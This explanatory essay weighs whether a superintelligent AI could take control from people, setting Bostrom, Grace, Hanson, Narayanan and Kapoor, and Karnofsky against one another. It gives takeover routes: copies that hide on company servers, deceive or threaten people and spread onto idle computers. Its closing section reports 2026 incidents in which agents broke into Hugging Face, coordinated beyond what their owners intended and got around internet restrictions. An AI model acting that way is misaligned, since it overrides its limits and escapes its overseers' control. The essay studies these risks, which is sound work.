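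With that value, *k* is about 0.56, so the feedback would more than double an initial gain before dying out. This is compatible with METR's finding of a doubled pace, because a *k* of one half could eventually double the growth from other sources.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would make *k* smaller, but they also think *k* is rising. The newer staff estimates also suggest that it is rising. Staff reported a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If productivity really doubled, it rose by more than 15 percent per point, unless the newer model scored at least five points higher. Such reports are too unreliable to show that research has passed the threshold, but they are a good reason not to treat 9 percent as fixed.

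The estimate also holds only if nothing else becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so researchers with more ideas may wait longer for chips. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Software that already runs at half its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Chips need buildings and electricity, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A machine trying to improve itself would need its owners' permission to use such facilities, or some way of taking them over.

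### Inventing technology

New technology could give a machine power that nobody else could match, especially if it invented a decisive weapon. AI has made striking progress in mathematics, including disproving the Jacobian Conjecture in 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, and a program can try many approaches using few resources.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, software and games. They think it might solve famous mathematical problems and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. If they are right, success in mathematics would be weak evidence of how soon AI could develop a new weapon, because a weapon has to work outside a computer.

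In the biology trial, language models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. Even a machine with a working design would be in Oppenheimer's position, because others would control the laboratories, materials and factories.

Surveillance may need less new equipment than Bostrom's other examples. Phones, cameras and payment systems already record much of what people do, and a more intelligent system could learn more from the same records. The main obstacle is access to the data, which a machine might get by hacking or from a government that gave it the job of surveillance.

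### Earning money

Money can buy most of what a program lacks, including computing power and human labour. There is good evidence that people will pay a lot for what AI systems do. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. These are the company's own figures, but they come from a prospectus, a document for investors in which false statements can have serious legal consequences. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

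Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing.

More importantly, Claude has no legal right to own anything, so this income belongs to Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, while a separate trust will appoint most of the board. Claude's work has made Anthropic's owners richer and more influential. To have money of its own, a system would need a person or company to hold the money, or would have to steal and hide it.

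The money can still make later systems more capable. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their theory, though they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in algorithms. The loop depends on customers and investors, who can decide to stop paying.

### Strategy

Strategy would let a machine combine its other abilities, for example by deciding whom to persuade first and when to stay unnoticed. It requires information about opponents, time to carry out a plan and some means of acting. It may be the most important superpower in a conflict with people, but there is very little evidence of how good current systems are at it.

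Chess programs plan far better than people, but chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. This result is self-reported too, and choosing a good next experiment is only a small part of strategy.

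Current systems can work on longer projects than earlier ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure. But a long task is much easier when nobody is working against you. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no rival adviser to point out flaws in the AI's argument.

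Strategic ability is hard to test because nobody can run the same election or war a hundred times with different planners. The outcome also depends on where each side starts, as it did for Cortés and Narváez. A realistic test would have to last months and include capable opponents who could change the rules. Until somebody runs one, forecasts of a machine's strategic ability will rest mostly on its performance at other tasks.

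### Information, physical work and consent

The six superpowers differ in how far they could take a machine that had only a computer and a network connection.

| Superpower | Possible through information alone | Needs physical work or consent |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing better algorithms | Chips, electricity and permission to use them |
| Strategizing | Making and revising plans | Somebody or something to carry them out |
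| Social manipulation | Talking to many people at once | The agreement of those people |
| Hacking | Stealing data, money and computing time | Keeping the stolen computers running |
| Technology research | Proofs, designs and simulations | Experiments, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Writing software and advising customers | Buyers and a legal owner for the income |

Of these routes, hacking depends least on other people, but even a hacked data centre needs electricity and staff to replace broken parts. Persuasion can be done entirely by exchanging information, but it works only if somebody decides to cooperate. Technology research depends most on physical work, at least if the aim is to build weapons.

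A machine could use one route to make up for what another lacks. It might steal money, for instance, and pay a technician who never learned who the employer was. The technician could do physical work that the machine couldn't, but would also be a witness who might become suspicious. Robots could eventually remove that risk, though somebody would first have to build enough of them and put the machine in charge of them.

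Consent may be easier to get than physical equipment because people often have good reasons to give it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to let AI improve itself, based on the belief that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, more than half of the 500 largest American companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September 2026. A useful machine might therefore receive computing power, money and access to important systems without deceiving anyone. Its owners and customers could take these back, but the more they relied on the machine, the more they would lose by doing so.

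## The argument from superintelligence to dominance

Anyone who can take back a machine's computers and money still controls it. The dominance claim is that a superintelligence would end up controlling people even if it started from a weak position. A defender of the claim needs three premises to infer this from the machine's intelligence.

1. A superintelligence would exceed humans in the abilities that gain power, such as persuasion, hacking and strategy.
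2. This advantage would outweigh what humans start with, which includes nearly all the world's resources, eight billion people and legal control of the machine itself.
3. No coalition of people and no rival AI system would stop it in time.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, since persuading, hacking and planning are cognitive tasks. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises, which compare the machine with everyone who might oppose it.

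The claim also assumes that the machine would try to take control. Grace thinks this depends on how hard that would be. She would like a good romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would take so much effort that it makes no sense as a step towards one. A superintelligence could presumably do it more easily, though nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, leaves motives aside and asks only whether AI systems could win if they tried. If they could, he thinks that alone should worry people, because very few things could end civilization even if they "tried".

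### How big the lead would have to be

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Like his superpowers, it depends on what everyone else can do. In *Superintelligence*, he compares how far the leading project is ahead of the next with how long machines take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it takes thirty years, several projects will probably go through it together.

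Suppose that both projects double their ability every *D* months and that the rival is *L* months behind. Then

leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

A leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as able as its rival if ability doubles every year, 64 times as able if it doubles every month, and 67 million times as able if it doubles every week.

These ratios are inexact because nobody has a unit for measuring ability. The leader also still has to turn its lead into power that others cannot resist. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not conquer the world with them, partly because it had few at first and its leaders had other aims.

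In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine may need strong superiority only "on one or two dimensions", because small advantages can compound very quickly. Their examples of minds that physics allows include ones that never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences, and ones that think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

At that speed, a machine would do 27 years of thinking in a day. This could be decisive in hacking, where defenders need hours to notice an attack and days to agree on a response. It would help much less if the machine's plan required a factory that takes two years to build, because the machine would wait the equivalent of 20,000 years. A pocket calculator is far faster than any person at arithmetic, but nobody considers it a threat. So superiority in one or two dimensions may be enough, but only if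 the outcome depends on them and the machine's opponents cannot buy the same advantage.

### Whether one system could stay ahead

Hanson doubts that any project would keep such an advantage to itself. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that companies buy most of their tools from one another and usually earn more by selling an improvement than by hiding it, so growth comes from the whole economy. He has estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since industrialization. He thinks artificial minds could shorten this to weeks or months. Even at that rate, a company that traded with everyone else would grow along with them. In terms of the formula, Hanson claims that *L* will be small, whatever happens to *D*.

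His historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart ran a laboratory in California whose staff built computer tools partly to make themselves better at building tools. They demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968, years before most people had seen a computer. The laboratory did not leave the rest of the economy behind, and other companies made most of the money from its ideas.

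Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools hardly changed the engineers' brains, which did most of the work, whereas an AI that improved AI would be changing what does the work. This difference makes Engelbart a weak guide to what such a system could do. But Hanson's point about leaks does not depend on how the improvement happens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first result of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, which suggests that leading developers are still close together. A sudden acceleration inside one company could change that, especially if the company stopped selling its best system.

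Hanson's argument also concerns only a single machine or project. If thousands of AI systems advanced together, none would dominate the others, but people could lose control to them as a group.

### Charlotte and David

Grace objects mainly to the second premise. In her example of clever Charlotte and well-resourced David, she identifies two assumptions that people tend to conflate, and she calls both questionable. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share, even from someone with more control. These assumptions conflict here, because David would benefit from the first and Charlotte from the second. A defender of the dominance claim has to believe that intelligence has the stronger effect.

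In the earlier calculation, Charlotte's resources grow by 50 percent a year and David's by 5 percent, and she overtakes him after 13 years. This assumes that he leaves her resources alone. Suppose he takes 30 percent of them at the end of each year. Her resources then grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 a year, the same as his, so she never catches up, even if he throws away everything he takes. The owner of an AI system can take all of its earnings. Grace expects such systems will generally receive no wages, since they don't need wages as an incentive to work.

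Starting with more control therefore helps David partly because it lets him change the rules. He loses this advantage if Charlotte can hide her resources or persuade him to stop taking them, and a superintelligence might be very good at both. But then she needs a specific way to escape his control, which her higher growth rate does not give her.

### One mind against a society

Grace's second objection is about scale, and she illustrated it with the Manhattan Project. She thinks a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person could at most contribute a lot to one research effort.

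She makes an exception for problems that adding more people cannot solve. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10. The first machine to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best person, but it has surpassed all of society, because a million people who can each solve a 9 still can't solve a 10. The objection is therefore strong for work that people can divide among themselves, such as building uranium plants, but weak where success depends on one difficult insight.

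The total amount of thinking the machines do also matters. Grace says that AI systems which together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Between those extremes, she asks how much of their thinking would go towards gaining power. Much of it might go towards the tasks their owners set, just as most human thinking goes towards ordinary work.

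A moderately superhuman system would probably add to the knowledge that everyone shares. Grace sees no more reason for it to build a private stock of knowledge than for a household to invent its own technology instead of earning a salary. If she is right, the people around the system become more capable too. But her comparison assumes that the system has roughly the same goals as a household. A system that planned to seize power would have a reason to keep a useful discovery to itself.

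### What people might refuse to give

What people can do depends greatly on their *affordances*, meaning the rights, access, money and positions that a society grants them. A president and an unemployed person of equal intelligence have very different amounts of power. Grace imagines a world where many AI systems pursue their own goals but cannot own property, vote or earn money, and most people treat them with suspicion. The systems are still very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will be persuaded that they are an oppressed minority and give them power. The main protection against this is widespread public understanding of the systems' goals.

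She adds that AI systems are hard to trust. An employer who cannot check what a system values may prefer a slower person or a simpler program, even if the system would have done the job well. This can be rational, because trusting the wrong system could do great harm.

The weakness of this objection is that it depends on people continuing to refuse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to a different critic, that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Many had bypassed the institutions that were supposed to be cautious. An American Medical Association survey found that only about 12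 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys probably counted different things, so neither figure shows how much authority doctors have given up.

Aggressive users can also hand over only what they control. A reckless company might let an AI system manage its bank account, but it cannot put the system in charge of a country's army. The AI Futures Project is more concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, whose decisions could give a system access to research computers and weapons, and influence over regulations. Whether affordances protect people therefore depends less on what the average office does than on what a few powerful organizations do, some of which are competing with one another.

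### The parallel with corporations

Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, and maximizing profit is not the same as serving humanity. They can do things no individual could, and they use their profits to gain more resources. By the same reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future from humans. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace suspects the argument proves too much.

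One could answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, that they aren't intelligent enough, or that they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. Grace accepts that any of these might be the relevant difference, but rightly says that the argument about AI must then mention it. Her parallel shows that the usual argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false.

The most important difference missing from the comparison is probably that corporations depend on people. A company cannot think much faster than its staff, and an employee can refuse an order, call a newspaper or join a competitor. Copies of a machine working together might do none of these things. To the extent that a superintelligence could replace human workers, it would be free of the main restraint on corporations.

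One corporation, the English East India Company, did conquer a large territory. It gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early 19th century it had around 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Its superior organization and access to credit helped, but it also had a royal charter, trading privileges and permission to raise an army. In 1858, after a rebellion, the British Parliament took away its territories and troops, but this did not return control to Indians, who had no vote in Parliament. So a for-profit organization can acquire the power of a state if governments grant it enough privileges, and a stronger government can sometimes take that power away.

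### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the dominance claim at an earlier point in the argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose dividing the vague idea of intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. They think power is what matters for how AI will affect the world.

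They argue that people gained power mostly through technology. Human biology has changed little since the Stone Age, but a person with a bulldozer can change far more of the landscape than one with a digging stick. They therefore count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. So they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

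Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. A new capability affects society only after somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it and organizations adapt. At each stage, people can decide what a system may do. Many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor even think people can keep control of AI without *alignment* (giving it the goals its makers intend), and that keeping control this way doesn't look especially hard.

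The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that comparing AI with "human plus AI" makes the human side win by definition, because anything the machine learns to do also counts for the human. It adds that AI systems can use tools too, including other AI systems. The reply cites chess as a parallel. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and until at least 2017 he maintained that such teams beat the strongest computers. The reply estimates that the human partner had stopped contributing anything by about 2013.

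Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they attribute this to speed and think that few other tasks are like chess. The reply's counterexample is protein structures, which computers now predict far more accurately than people ever did, although speed was not the main obstacle. This is a good objection to their explanation but less damaging to their view of power, since biologists have become more capable by using the predictions.

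Chess shows a more serious weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A person and an AI together can do at least as much as the AI alone if the AI helps. If it works against her, she has only her own abilities and whatever tools she can still trust. The dominance claim is about that situation, so they cannot answer it merely by counting AI among human tools. Their answer has to depend on the external limits and on how well people can enforce them.

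The AI Futures Project replies to their doubts about the word "superintelligence" by citing a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and others argued that no machine could be larger than a human, because size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than a person. The parody is a good reply to the claim that one mind cannot be far more intelligent than another, but it doesn't address the distinction between capability and power, since a pilot decides where a jumbo jet goes even though the jet is much bigger.

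Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and testing this could help settle the dispute. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is barely against anyone's interests, so the result makes the prediction less likely to hold but does not refute it.

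Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, though they still expect outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and has a stake in the matter, thinks an AI capable of developing its own successor might come soon (*Import AI 458*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback in AI research did not yet sustain itself. If it did, Narayanan and Kapoor's defence would rest almost entirely on limits such as factories, laws and access.

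### If machines inherit culture as well

Many of these objections rest on the idea that humans owe their power to society and not to individual intelligence. But a machine might gain the advantages of a society too. Developers have already trained language models on much of what people have written. Unlike a human engineer, a trained system can be copied, and the copies can exchange long documents in seconds. Grace concedes that this could leave AI systems in an even better position than the simple story about intelligence suggests. This is the best answer to critics who stress culture, because even if they are right about the past, there is still reason to worry about machines.

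It has limits, however. People also inherit knowledge through habits, apprenticeships and objects. A factory owner benefits from the thinking of the engineers who designed the machinery, even if nobody could write all of it down. An AI system would benefit in the same way only if somebody let it run the factory. Copies of one program may also be a poor substitute for a varied population. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory of the collective brain, innovation depends partly on differences between people. A million identical copies might all overlook the same idea. Developers could reduce this problem by training different systems or giving copies different experiences.

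Inherited culture thus gives a lone mind much of what a society has, but it doesn't make up for not owning the land, factories and power stations, even for a whole society.

### Karnofsky's case from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, if there were enough of them and they worked together. He notes that training a system takes much more computation than running it, so whoever has enough computers to train one can then run a great many copies.

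He bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain and other living things to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that one copy, working at human speed, needs 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could then run

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work.

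A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years of work, or 317 million copies running for one year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's five billion people of working age. Because the copies don't sleep, they would equal about 1.4 billion full-time employees, if each employee works 2,000 hours a year.

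The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 32 million copies. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his, though human-level AI would then arrive later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei relates his figure of millions of faster copies to the size of the data centres expected by about 2027. Each million of these copies would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people. All these estimates undermine Grace's comparison between one machine and the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project, because a single company could run enough copies to do the thinking of many Manhattan Projects.

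From there, Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so their population might soon reach billions. People could switch off the computers, but he thinks the copies could prepare for this. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. With a secure base, they could build weapons or take over other people's machines. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

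Keeping the number of AI systems small would not necessarily help. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky quotes, describes a world with many idle computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere". One escaped system could copy itself onto the idle computers with little competition.

Karnofsky also answers Hanson, arguing that a balance of power between rival AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are on their side. If AIs everywhere prefer to cooperate with one another, the outcome depends on their total number and resources.

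However, he assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. Greater numbers don't guarantee victory, as Mann's example of twenty guards and a thousand prisoners showed. Copies of one program have an advantage over prisoners, because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself. But their owners can give different copies different information, or stage fake opportunities to revolt, so that no copy can tell whether a real revolt has begun. Systems from different companies have less in common, and it is not obvious why they should side with each other instead of with the people who run them.

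The plan also depends on human accomplices. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeover only humans run into "friction", Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that goes wrong in war. He compares the imagined AI to Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in isolation and badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond because his spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that relied on bribed or frightened people would get bad information too, and some of them would cheat it. Uber and Lyft drivers have already worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

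Elkus doesn't claim this makes a takeover impossible. A machine in contact with thousands of people could compare their stories and wouldn't need them all to be loyal. People trying to stop it would also face friction, since they would have to agree that the danger was real, persuade governments to act and find every copy of the machine. Elkus's objection is more convincing against a plan that depends on many people doing exactly what the machine expects than against one that needs only money and a few rented buildings.

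### Who could stop the systems of 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence about the third premise. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

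On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

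These decisions show that OpenAI still controlled whether its models trained, ran and reached customers. They also support Grace's point about trust. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from millions of potential users because it could not rely on the model, however capable it was. Doing so meant giving up sales and time, so commercial pressure does not always stop a developer from holding back a model.

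These pauses are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. None of these models was superintelligent, and OpenAI could pause them because it ran the computers. It could not have switched off a copy that somebody had stolen or that was running secretly elsewhere. The pauses were also voluntary, so they don't show that OpenAI's competitors would pause their models, or that OpenAI would if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

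The delay before the first pause is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. So AI systems can already coordinate in ways their owners did not intend. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test would be scored. They made no known attempt to stop OpenAI from switching them off, so the incident does not show whether OpenAI could have done so if they had resisted.
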